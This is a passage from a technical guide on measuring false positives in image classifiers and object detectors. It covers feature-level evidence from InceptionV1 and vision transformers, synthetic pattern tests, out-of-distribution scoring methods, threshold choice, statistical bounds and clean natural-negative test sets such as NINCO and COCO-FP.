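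Each neuron's response fell gradually as the curve turned away from the neuron's best orientation. Colour and brightness made little difference, and a wide range of radii worked. Even a straight edge at the right orientation produced a partial response, so the researchers suspected that the neurons might respond to any shape with that orientation. To test this, they drew angles, which produced weaker responses than curves did. The response rose as they gradually rounded the corner into an arc, which is good evidence that curvature itself affects these neurons' responses.

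The responses also sometimes shifted by several standard deviations after changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely notice. The researchers report the same weakness in Gabor-like units as early as the second layer. A tester who draws only one pattern for each orientation could easily pick one that produces an unusually weak response, so it's safer to draw several that differ slightly.

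The ten neurons don't cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tested sparse autoencoder features with the same kind of drawings and found detectors for several of the missing orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons and the autoencoder features are fragments of one shared representation. They looked for groups of up to 16 directions in the layer's activity instead of single directions, and found one group that stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, three simple waves, repeating once, twice and three times per turn, accounted for 89% of the variation in that group. If they are right, testing with curves of every orientation is better than testing with only the curve that most activates a single neuron.

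These experiments measured responses inside InceptionV1, not the labels it gave to the drawings.

### Gabor noise added to photographs

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, measured final outputs. They reasoned that if early filters resemble Gabor patterns, noise made of such patterns should disturb a network more than ordinary noise would. They made this noise by scattering copies of one Gabor pattern over the image and adding them up. All copies in an image had the same orientation and spacing, so the result looked like uneven stripes. They then evened out the contrast.

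They drew the orientation, spacing and width at random for each of 1,000 patterns. (The paper prints the spacing parameter as a frequency, but its values, 1.5 to 9, make sense only as a period in pixels.) They added every pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no colour value by more than 12 of the 256 levels. For comparison, they added 1,000 patterns of random noise in which each colour value went up or down by 12. The table gives the share of photographs whose predicted class changed, for the median pattern of each kind:

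| Network | Gabor noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |

The figures show that structured noise disturbs these networks much more than unstructured noise of the same maximum strength. They compare each prediction with the network's own earlier one, right or wrong, so they aren't error rates. Co and colleagues added this noise to photographs and never showed it alone, so the figures also aren't false positive rates for Gabor patterns, and we can't infer from them what VGG-19 would output for stripes on a grey background.

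A changed prediction can still be a false report of an object. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) gives an example in which a classifier was 71% confident that a photograph showed a tabby cat. Adding a computer-generated pattern changed its top answer to "shower curtain" at 24%, ahead of "tabby" at 16% and "quilt" at 14%. In the object detector YOLO v3, the patterns tended to cause the opposite error, hiding real objects.

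The ranking of the networks depended on the kind of noise. ResNet-50 changed more predictions than VGG-19 under random noise but fewer under striped Gabor noise, so a tester can't infer how a network will perform on stripes from a good result on random noise. The three networks also shared some weaknesses. The ten patterns that affected VGG-19 most changed about 70% of its predictions, and they also changed 51% to 53% of ResNet-50's and 38% to 39% of Inception v3's, more than most patterns did. The effect varied even more from photograph to photograph than from pattern to pattern. On VGG-19, a quarter of the photographs changed class under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under at most 18%.

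It is less certain that the match with early filters causes the effect. Co and colleagues didn't record the responses inside the networks, leaving that to future work. Orientation made little difference, which fits a first layer with filters at many angles but also fits other explanations. Their 2018 experiments also used Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture from film graphics that they turned into bands. It contains no Gabor patterns but still worked as an attack, so perhaps regular edges of almost any kind are enough.

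### From an early response to a class

A strong early response doesn't determine the label. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair demonstrate this most clearly in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They tested AlexNet with shapes that physiologists had designed for recordings from monkeys. The set has 51 simple closed outlines in up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images, which they showed in white on black.

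In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the shapes produced about as wide a range of responses as photographs did, and often a wider one. From the sixth layer on, the range for shapes was a third to a half as wide as the range for photographs. Some photographs produced high class probabilities at the output, but the shapes didn't. The researchers also took the ten units in each layer that were best tuned to curved outlines, and compared each unit's strongest response to any of 50,000 photographs with its strongest response to any shape. In the second to fourth layers, the strongest response to a photograph was on average about twice the strongest response to a shape. It was 4 to 5 times as strong in the sixth and seventh layers, and more than 8 times as strong in the last.

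A plausible reason is that the later units combine shape with texture and colour, which plain white shapes lack. The shapes still had some influence at the output. Among the ten best-tuned units in the last layer, those for ping-pong balls, golf balls and bathing caps responded most to shapes with rounded tops, while those for red wolves and kit foxes responded most to shapes with two upward points, like ears. So the features indicated which classes a shape would make more likely, although none of the shapes brought a class close to certainty. Other images might, since the evolutionary searches described earlier found patterns with no object in them that AlexNet labelled with high confidence.

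*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) shows how much depends on the layers in between. Each image holds 256 small Gabor patterns on a jittered 16×16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patterns line up along a path, which people can see as a contour. Each of these has a matching image with the same patterns in the same places, except that those 12 point in random directions. Both images therefore contain the same kind of local detail, and a filter that covers only one pattern at a time can't distinguish them.

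For each layer of AlexNet, Doshi and colleagues trained a simple yes-or-no classifier to detect the contour from that layer's responses, with chance accuracy at 50%. With ordinary ImageNet training, accuracy peaked at 68%, in the deeper layers. After further training of the whole network on this task, it peaked at 94.3%, though an early layer still reached only about 60%. The network's design was the same both times, so no one could have predicted from its design and first filters whether the later layers would detect the contour.

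Knowledge of features is more reliable for ruling tests out. If no early filter responds to a pattern, the network has no signal to classify, so a correct rejection of that pattern isn't reassuring. Such knowledge can also suggest which classes to watch, such as ball-like classes when the pattern is a disc. Only running the network will show its confidence on a given pattern or the share of patterns that cause false positives.

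### Units that respond to several things

A unit's name may describe only part of what activates it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes a neuron in the second layer that researchers had been unable to classify. A sparse autoencoder split its activity into several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, contrasts between colours and complex Gabor patterns. Testing the neuron with a grating would have revealed only part of this activity. In the fifth layer, one neuron responds to curves at two very different orientations, and much of its activity separates into two ordinary curve detectors.

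Drawn patterns can also give a misleading picture of a unit. Another InceptionV1 neuron, one layer deeper, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs explained these responses by showing that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. For a tester predicting false positives, "cup" is a much more useful clue than "curve". Before drawing patterns for a unit, it makes sense to check the photographs that activate it most and some that activate it only moderately, since the strongest examples may all come from one of its several roles.

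### Transformers

A vision transformer works on patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, instead of sliding small filters over the image pixel by pixel. Its later layers can combine information from any patch with any other. Stripes whose period equals the patch width look identical in every patch, and finer stripes can produce false coarse patterns. Mohan and colleagues therefore limited how fine their gratings were.

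Even so, the broad order of features is similar. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) compared several transformers with ResNet-50 and found that both kinds of network progress from colours through textures to objects, although in the middle layers the transformers had more units for objects and ResNet-50 had more for textures. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) grouped images by how many edges they had, how warm their colours were and how rough their texture was. In the early layers of one convolutional network and three transformers, images from the same group tended to lie close together. This grouping faded in the later layers of the two models trained as classifiers, but lasted until late in the other two, DINOv2 and iGPT.

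The depth at which a network's responses best reflect the orientation of stripes depends on how the network was trained. Mohan and colleagues measured how well the similarity between a network's responses to two gratings matches the difference in their angles. In the DINO family, which learns without labels, the match stayed strong to about 60% of the network's depth. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, it collapsed after the first tenth. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. Inspecting only the first layer of a transformer would miss most of this, so the response curves have to cover the whole depth. The study tested only orientation in gratings, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture how these models handle orientation in natural scenes.

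Results from photographs don't always carry over to synthetic shapes. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a simple read-out could identify which side of a boundary belongs to the object. Read-outs from the early layers were useful on photographs but roughly at chance on synthetic shapes, so they had probably relied on cues that merely accompany objects in photographs.

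White noise, which the 3×3 filter hardly responds to, can still cause a lot of activity deep inside a transformer. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They extracted features from its activity with sparse autoencoders that had never processed a photograph, then looked for the photographs that activated each feature most. For many features, these photographs shared a clear theme. When they added some of the features to the network's activity for an unrelated photograph, the network's label changed to match the theme. In a separate experiment, cutting photographs into pieces and shuffling the pieces increased the number of active features, mainly in the middle layers.

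The noise experiment didn't measure false positives, meaning how often CLIP gives noise a confident label. But a tester who left out noise because the first layer's filters barely respond to it would be relying on the wrong layer.

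## Building and scoring a set of pattern tests

A pattern test is a batch of generated images of one simple kind, such as black frames or stripes, that a sound system should reject. A useful set covers many kinds, because the response of the early filters is a poor guide to what the later layers will do. Building and scoring the set takes five steps:

1. Choose several families of patterns.
2. Generate a few hundred images per family, in the same sizes and file formats as the real inputs.
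3. Pass them through the software that prepares real images for the network.
4. Fix the acceptance threshold, using in-distribution images only.
5. Count how many images the system accepts, separately for each family.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein published a well-documented set of 17 image families, with 400 images each, alongside *In or Out?*. They call the families "OOD unit-tests", like the small automatic checks programmers write for individual parts of a program.

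### Choosing the families

The table gives the recipes for all 17, with colour values from 0 to 1. The last column lists a possible source for each image or what it tests, though these often match real faults only loosely.

| Family | Recipe | What it imitates or probes |
|---|---|---|
| Black; white | All colour values 0; all 1 | Covered lens or lost signal; overexposure |
| Grey | One random brightness for the whole frame | Blocked or fogged camera |
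| Single colour | One random colour for the whole frame | Plain surface filling the view |
| Three bands (two families) | Three equal bands in random colours, or in colours made only of 0s and 1s | A few long, straight edges |
| Horizontal stripes; vertical stripes | 4, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 equal stripes in random colours | Row or column faults in a sensor; edge detectors |
| Uniform noise; Gaussian noise | Each colour value drawn separately, either evenly from 0 to 1 or from a bell curve around 0.5 | Static; sensor noise |
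| Two-valued noise | Each colour value 0 or 1 with equal chance | Static at the highest possible contrast |
| Smoothed noise (three families) | Heavily blurred uniform noise with the contrast stretched again | Soft clouds of colour without edges |
| Shuffled pixels (two families) | An ImageNet photograph with its pixels in random order, sharp or blurred | Reliance on colour alone |
| Blobs | Blurred random values, with everything below 0.75 set to 0 | Rounded shapes with sharp edges |

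The noise families differ mainly in strength. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29, and two-valued noise has 0.5, the most that a range from 0 to 1 allows. Each Gaussian noise image has one of seven standard deviations, from 0.05 (faint grain on grey) to 0.5. At 0.5, about a third of the values fall outside the range and become fully dark or fully bright.

Shuffling a photograph's pixels preserves the exact amount of each colour but destroys every shape. If a network still gives the shuffled image the same label as the original, colour alone was probably enough to produce that label.

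The set lacks fine stripes. On an input 224 pixels wide, 4 to 20 equal stripes are each 56 to 11 pixels thick, much thicker than the two-pixel stripes that best suit a small edge filter. A tester should therefore add gratings and Gabor patterns at the orientations and spacings that suit the network's filters.

Real faults often damage a picture instead of replacing it. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) simulates dead pixels and striping, the most common defects in CMOS camera chips, on photographs from CIFAR-100. The system accepted 40% of the damaged photographs as familiar with a widely used score called energy, and 3.3% with the paper's proposed method. But these photographs still show their objects, so accepting one isn't a false positive. To test for false positives, a tester can apply the same damage to a black frame or a photograph with no known object.

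### From file to network

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and the software shrinks them before passing them to the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave each pattern the size and file format of a randomly chosen ImageNet image so that the software would process it the same way.

This affects noise in particular. If the software halves a noise image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, the standard deviation of uniform noise falls from 0.29 to 0.14. JPEG compression also removes some fine detail, so the network receives much milder noise than the tester generated. This is correct for imitating a faulty sensor, because real sensor noise goes through the same steps. A memory error just before the network would not, so to imitate one, the tester should insert the pattern after the resizing.

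Testers can also make a mistake with colour rescaling. The software for many ImageNet networks subtracts an average colour and divides by the typical spread of colour values. Black then becomes about −2, and an array of zeros represents a brownish grey, so a tester who skips this software and feeds the network zeros is testing that grey instead of a black frame.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the tester runs the system on in-distribution images it wasn't trained on, sorts their scores and picks the value that 95% of them reach. With 2,000 images, 100 should fall below the threshold. A pattern is accepted if its score is at or above the threshold. Networks tend to be more confident about their training images, so using those would set the threshold too high. The measured FPR would then be too low, and in use the system would reject more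 than 5% of familiar images.

The resulting threshold can be low. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained to recognise the ImageNet classes, and found that 95% of photographs received a confidence of at least 38%. An image can therefore count as a false positive without the near-certainty that the search experiments produced.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, recommend reporting FPR99 as well as FPR95. Their example is a food-sorting machine that has to remove foreign objects. Out of a million good almonds, a threshold that accepts 95% throws away 50,000, which few companies would tolerate. A threshold that accepts 99% throws away only 10,000, but it also lets through more stones and glass. FPR99 measures the share of foreign objects that get through at that threshold. If the system will run there, FPR95 measures its errors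 at a stricter threshold than the one it will use.

Measuring FPR99 reliably takes more data, because the threshold depends on the lowest 1% of scores. With 1,000 in-distribution images, that is only ten images, so a threshold meant to reject 1% of familiar inputs could actually reject between about 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Krumpl and colleagues point out that FPR99 needs large test sets, but the smallest of their four tasks has only about 2,700 in-distribution test images, so its threshold depends on about 27 of them.

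If the system already has a fixed threshold, the tester should count acceptances at that threshold too, since users will encounter that setting. For an object detector, the image's score can again be the highest confidence of any box.

### How the methods score an image

The score doesn't have to be the network's confidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives that work on a finished network without retraining it. Several use the network's features, meaning the list of numbers that the last layer receives and turns into logits. The main ones in the results below are:

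- **Confidence** is the highest class probability, as before.
- **Energy** is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all classes. Unlike confidence, it depends on the overall level of the logits. In the earlier example with logits of −90 and −100, the energy score is about −90, which would stand out if photographs normally score around 10.
- **Mahalanobis distance** compares the image's features with the average features of each class. It divides differences by how much the features normally vary in each direction, and the distance to the nearest class average gives the score. A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all classes together.
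- **Cosine similarity** also compares the features with each class average, but only by the angle between the two lists of numbers.
- **KNN** (k-nearest neighbours) measures how far the features are from those of the most similar training images.
- **ViM** (virtual-logit matching) finds the directions in which the features of training images vary most, then measures how much of the new image's features lies outside them. It turns that amount into an extra logit for "none of these".
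- **GRAM** uses several layers instead of one. It records which features tend to be active together in training images and measures how far a new image departs from that.

All of them need a threshold, and the procedure for setting it is the same.

### Results of the 17 tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested combinations of 11 scoring methods with 26 ImageNet classifiers, as well as two versions of CLIP used without training on ImageNet. They suggest counting a combination as failing a pattern test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in the family when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar photographs.

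The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. "Pretrained" means the network first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,800 categories. All numbers are percentages of images accepted. The last column is an average over 64 classes of natural photographs that contain no ImageNet object.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Horizontal stripes | Two-valued noise | Natural photographs |
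|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 51.9 |
| ViT, pretrained: ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 32.6 |
| ViT, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
| ViT, pretrained: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| ConvNeXt: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0 | 64.7 |
| ConvNeXt: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 65.4 |
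| ConvNeXt: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 65.8 |
| ConvNeXt: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 | 61.3 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 47.2 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.2 |

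Pattern families that look almost the same can give opposite results. With ViM, the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted every grey frame but only 0.5% of frames in a random colour. Random colours are hardly ever grey, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that blank frames were safe. Also with ViM, the transformer accepted all white frames, no black frames and 46% of grey frames. That would fit a model that accepts any blank frame above about half brightness.

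The direction of stripes also affects acceptance. Using confidence, the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted 13.5% of the horizontal stripes but only 0.2% of the vertical ones, which is one image in 400. DeiT3, a transformer, accepted 57.5% of the horizontal stripes and 0.5% of the vertical ones in the version without pretraining. This may be because photographs contain many horizontal bands, such as sky above sea above sand, but the experiment didn't test that.

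ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while cosine similarity did so on only seven. Pretraining generally reduced the number of failures, but many pretrained networks still had serious ones.

On ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted all the black frames while cosine similarity accepted none, even though both compare the same features with the same class averages. This may be because a blank image produces small feature values, which lie close to the averages in distance but point in an unusual direction. The two scores also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

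### Why each family needs its own count

Suppose a system accepts every black frame and rejects everything else, so it fails whenever something covers the lens. Its average FPR over 17 families is still 5.9%, which is below the 10% limit, and over 25 families it would be 4%.

An average also gives every family the same weight, although a camera in daily use is far more likely to produce a black frame than coloured blobs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests, which should be zero for a good system, next to the results for natural images. They let the user choose the limit for failing a test. Ten per cent is rather high for any pattern likely to occur in use, so it's best to publish the rate for every family along with the count.

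### What 400 images can show

If a system accepts none of 400 images, its true FPR for that family may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and each image is an independent draw from the recipe, the chance that the system accepts none of n images is (1 − p)^n. For n = 400, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.75%. A higher rate would produce at least one acceptance more than 95% of the time, so 0.75% is a reasonable upper bound.

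In general, zero acceptances among n images put the upper bound on the rate at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 500 images the bound is 0.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 images. A single acceptance among 400 images raises the bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

Results near the 10% limit are uncertain too. If a system accepts 40 of 400 images, its true rate could be between about 7% and 13%. A system that accepts 39 images passes and one that accepts 41 fails, but a difference of two images is too small to show that their true rates differ.

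The rule requires images that differ from each other. The software resizes all 400 black frames to the same input, so they amount to one image, and the result can only be 0% or 100%. The same is true of white frames. To learn more about dark frames, a tester could make each one different by adding faint noise, a few bright pixels or a slight tint.

Grey frames have only 256 possible shades, and 400 random draws will cover about 200 of them. Testing all 256 once is easier and gives an exact answer for the shades, with no need for a statistical bound.

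Even with 400 different images, the bound applies only to images made with the same recipe. A network that rejects every test image with stripes at least 11 pixels thick may still accept images with stripes two pixels thick.

### A larger comparison

Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 scoring methods on ICONIC-444, a dataset of 3.1 million photographs in 444 classes, mostly of food. The photographs come from an industrial sorting machine, which captures each object as it falls past a blue backlight. The researchers defined four classification tasks, in which a network distinguishes seven classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 foods.

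Their pattern tests consist of 25 types with 500 images each. Most follow the recipes in the first table, and some are adapted to the machine. A solid blue frame, for example, resembles what the camera records when nothing is falling. Another type shows a triangle, ellipse or other simple shape in a random colour on a blue background, which imitates the layout of a real photograph without showing any food.

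One type is debatable as a test for false positives because it's an in-distribution photograph with its colour channels swapped, and it still shows the almond. This type alone can add up to 4 percentage points to an average over 25 types.

The next table shows the results for some of the methods, averaged over the 25 types, the four tasks, two network designs (ResNet-18 and a small transformer) and three training runs of each. "Other food" means foods outside the task.

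| Score | FPR95, patterns | FPR99, patterns | FPR95, other food |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.44% | 2.40% | 35.74% |
| ViM | 14.07% | 23.87% | 45.37% |
| KNN | 20.26% | 35.14% | 43.75% |
| Mahalanobis | 23.74% | 32.54% | 48.23% |
| OpenMax | 27.29% | 64.33% | 44.06% |
| ODIN | 29.01% | 39.51% | 47.70% |
| Energy | 53.80% | 68.90% | 59.77% |
| Confidence | 62.36% | 79.69% | 68.81% |
| ASH-b | 81.82% | 88.67% | 86.50% |
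| RankFeat | 93.83% | 97.21% | 92.35% |

The choice of threshold can change which method scores better, as it does with OpenMax and ODIN. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class based on how far an image lies from the known classes. ODIN divides the logits by a constant and changes the image slightly before measuring confidence. At FPR95, OpenMax does slightly better on patterns. At FPR99, OpenMax accepts 64% of the patterns and ODIN 40%, so a company that chose by FPR95 but ran its machine at 99% would have picked the worse method.

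Krumpl and colleagues report only averages over the 25 types, which limits what we can learn from the figures. GRAM's average of 0.44% does rule out the possibility that it accepted every image of one type in every run, because that type alone would have raised the average to at least 4%. ViM's 14% could mean that it accepts every image of three or four types or a few images of every type.

Results also varied widely between runs. Mahalanobis distance averaged 24% on patterns with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so it must have done very well with some networks and tasks and very badly with others.

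Confidence did much worse here than in most of the ImageNet results above. The networks, the patterns and the familiar images all differ, and any of these could contribute. Pretraining seems to explain part of the gap. On the almond task, a small ConvNeXt scored by confidence accepted 85% of the patterns when trained from scratch, but 36% when it started from ImageNet weights. However, a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k still accepted 86%, so pretraining doesn't reliably fix the problem.

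The contrast is even sharper for CLIP, which can score an image by how well it matches the best-fitting class name, without training on either set of photographs. With ImageNet's class names, CLIP-B/16 failed one of the 17 tests, accepting 17% of that family. On the almond task it accepted 99% of the patterns. Even after Krumpl and colleagues had adjusted the class descriptions, it labelled only 35% of the almond photographs correctly. When a network barely recognises the familiar images, their scores are low, and a threshold that accepts 95% of them probably has to be low enough to accept almost anything. A network that does well on one task therefore still needs to be tested on another.

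### Patterns and natural images

A method that rejects patterns may still accept photographs of unfamiliar objects, and vice versa. On the pretrained transformer in the ImageNet tests, KNN passed all 17 pattern tests but accepted 63% of the natural photographs, the worst result of the 11 methods. ViM accepted only 33% of the photographs but failed on white and grey frames. Relative Mahalanobis did better than confidence on natural images for most of the networks, but it was one of the three methods that failed several pattern tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Mahalanobis distance did well on both kinds of image with the pretrained transformer, passing every pattern test and getting the best result on natural photographs.

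GRAM has the opposite weakness to ViM. It rejected nearly all the patterns from ICONIC-444, but on the almond task with a ResNet-18 it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold, though a person would never confuse either with an almond. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that similar texture or overall shape causes many such errors, and a wood pellet is roughly the size and shape of an almond. A black frame has neither texture nor shape, so rejecting it doesn't show that a system can reject wood pellets.

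Tests with other kinds of unfamiliar input suggest the same. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) compared detection methods on five kinds, including new classes, corrupted photographs and photographs that show two known classes at once. It reports how often a method scores a random ImageNet photograph as more familiar than a random unusual image, so guessing gives 50%. On a vision transformer, ViM reached 96% for new classes but 80% for corrupted photographs. Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers reached 96% for corrupted photographs but 26% for photographs with two classes, which it usually rated as more familiar than ordinary ones. None of the five kinds consists of simple patterns, so this is only indirect evidence about black frames or stripes.

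Improvements made for natural images need a new pattern test for the same reason. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales each image's features to the same length before measuring the distance. On five collections of natural images, this made Mahalanobis distance more accurate across many networks, and the relative version improved in 39 of 44 cases. If black frames pass because their feature values are small, the same rescaling might also stop them, and one black frame per network is enough to test this.

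## Testing with images and questions where the object is absent

A detector that rejects every black frame and every field of stripes may still mistake a jacket on the ground for a person. Finding mistakes that depend on real objects and their surroundings requires natural negatives, which are ordinary photographs without the target object. Someone has to check that a photograph of a garden contains no dog, which is already certain for a generated black frame.

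### Known objects in "unknown" images

Many test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images contain a lot of familiar objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of 12 sets used to test ImageNet classifiers, and searched them for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows the percentage of images with such an object in seven of the sets, excluding unclear cases. Each figure is accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

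| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (outdoor and indoor scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O (images that an older network labels confidently) | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (images that people sorted by hand) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

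This contamination has two causes. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class. For example, Places has a category for hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the category doesn't overlap, but a picture happens to contain a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Comparing lists of class names can reveal the overlapping categories, but someone has to look at the images to find the stray objects.

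If a network recognises the plane, it is right to accept the image, but the test counts a false positive. Let c be the contaminated share of the test set, a the share of contaminated images that the system accepts, and f its true FPR on clean images. Then

measured FPR = c·a + (1 − c)·f

In an invented example, a strong system recognises 80% of the stray objects and has a true FPR of 10%, while a weak one recognises 40% and has a true FPR of 20%. On a set like Species, with c = 0.57, the strong system's measured FPR would be 50% and the weak one's 31%. The ranking is reversed because the weak system misses more known objects, and each miss counts as a correct rejection. Even a perfect system that accepts 95% of familiar images would have a measured FPR of about 57% on Places.

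This happens with real networks too. One test image shows a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and this was counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so this was counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 26 percentage points with confidence as the score and by 33 with Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the better score's advantage. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained a known object.

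Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 photographs in 64 categories, in addition to the pattern tests described earlier. They cleaned it as follows:

1. They chose candidate categories, mostly from existing datasets, and checked the definitions against dictionaries, Wikipedia and biological classifications. The northern elephant seal, for example, doesn't count as a sea lion, partly because it has no external ears.
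2. They looked at every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes next to each image.
3. They removed any image with a known object in it, even a partly visible one, and any image they were unsure about.
4. They also removed images that didn't show the named category, such as photographs of animal tracks.

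The five suggestions are a sensible aid to memory, though people using them might overlook objects that this particular transformer misses.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a larger clean set of 31,807 images in 637 categories. They removed every category above or below an ImageNet class in the hierarchy of word meanings. They also removed all living things, because biological names overlap in too many ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out violas because they look just like violins in a photograph. They spent another six hours reviewing the images, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person looked at them all. This check was much lighter than NINCO's. A tester with a few hundred negatives has time to use NINCO's slower method.

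### From unrelated scenes to look-alikes

A clean test set can still be too easy. Natural negatives range from scenes that have nothing to do with the target to objects that people confuse with it. For a pedestrian detector, the range might look like this:

| Kind of negative | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated scene | A plate of food |
| Usual surroundings without the target | An empty pedestrian crossing |
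| Things that usually accompany the target | A parked pushchair, a coat on a bench |
| Look-alikes | A shop-window dummy, a statue |

The range matters because error rates vary widely along it. The pretrained transformer scored by Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 27.5% on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, mostly as barn spiders. Few people could tell these animals apart either, but the model also accepted foods that people do tell apart, including 84% of doughnuts, often as bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, often as burritos.

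The network under test had no class for fur seals. A transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21k categories, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly and called only 6% of them sea lions, so information missing from the photographs can't explain the fur seal result.

Different networks are also confused by different look-alikes. A pretrained ConvNeXt had trouble with the long-tailed silverfish, an insect that the transformer usually rejected. A tester can therefore start with look-alikes that people would name, but should add some that the network confuses with the object, and report results for each kind separately.

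Negatives should also come from the same source as the positives. Yang and colleagues found that many recent scores respond more to a change in an image's style than to a new kind of object. They compared drawings and other renditions of known classes with photographs of unknown classes, matched for distance from the training images, and the scores flagged the renditions more readily. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but made the image much less familiar according to two of the scores. If all the positives come from a roadside camera and all the negatives from the internet, a low FPR may only show that the system can distinguish the two sources. Using frames from the same camera when nobody is there avoids this problem.

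### Object detectors on photographs without their objects

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is the standard test for object detectors, with 80 categories and 5,000 validation images. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, added 3,772 ImageNet photographs that contain none of the 80 categories, so any box a detector draws on them is a false positive. They selected the photographs in four steps:

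1. They dropped the ImageNet categories that overlap with COCO's, which left about 600 of the 1,000.
2. They ran Co-DETR, one of the best detectors at the time, on 50 images per category and dropped the categories in which it drew few or no boxes.
3. From the rest, they kept only images on which Co-DETR drew a box with a confidence above 0.3, and removed by hand those that did contain a COCO object.
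4. They kept at most the 100 most confident errors per category. Where several categories caused the same error, they kept the worst. Co-DETR took koalas, sea lions and dugongs for bears, for instance, so only the dugongs stayed.

The result has 50 categories, which they combined with the ordinary COCO images. They scored detectors by average precision (AP). To compute AP for one category, the tester sorts all its boxes from most to least confident, works out the precision each time the detector reaches a higher recall, and averages these values. AP50 counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The table gives AP50 averaged over the 80 categories:

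| Detector | COCO | With the extra images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| YOLOv5-X | 68.9 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

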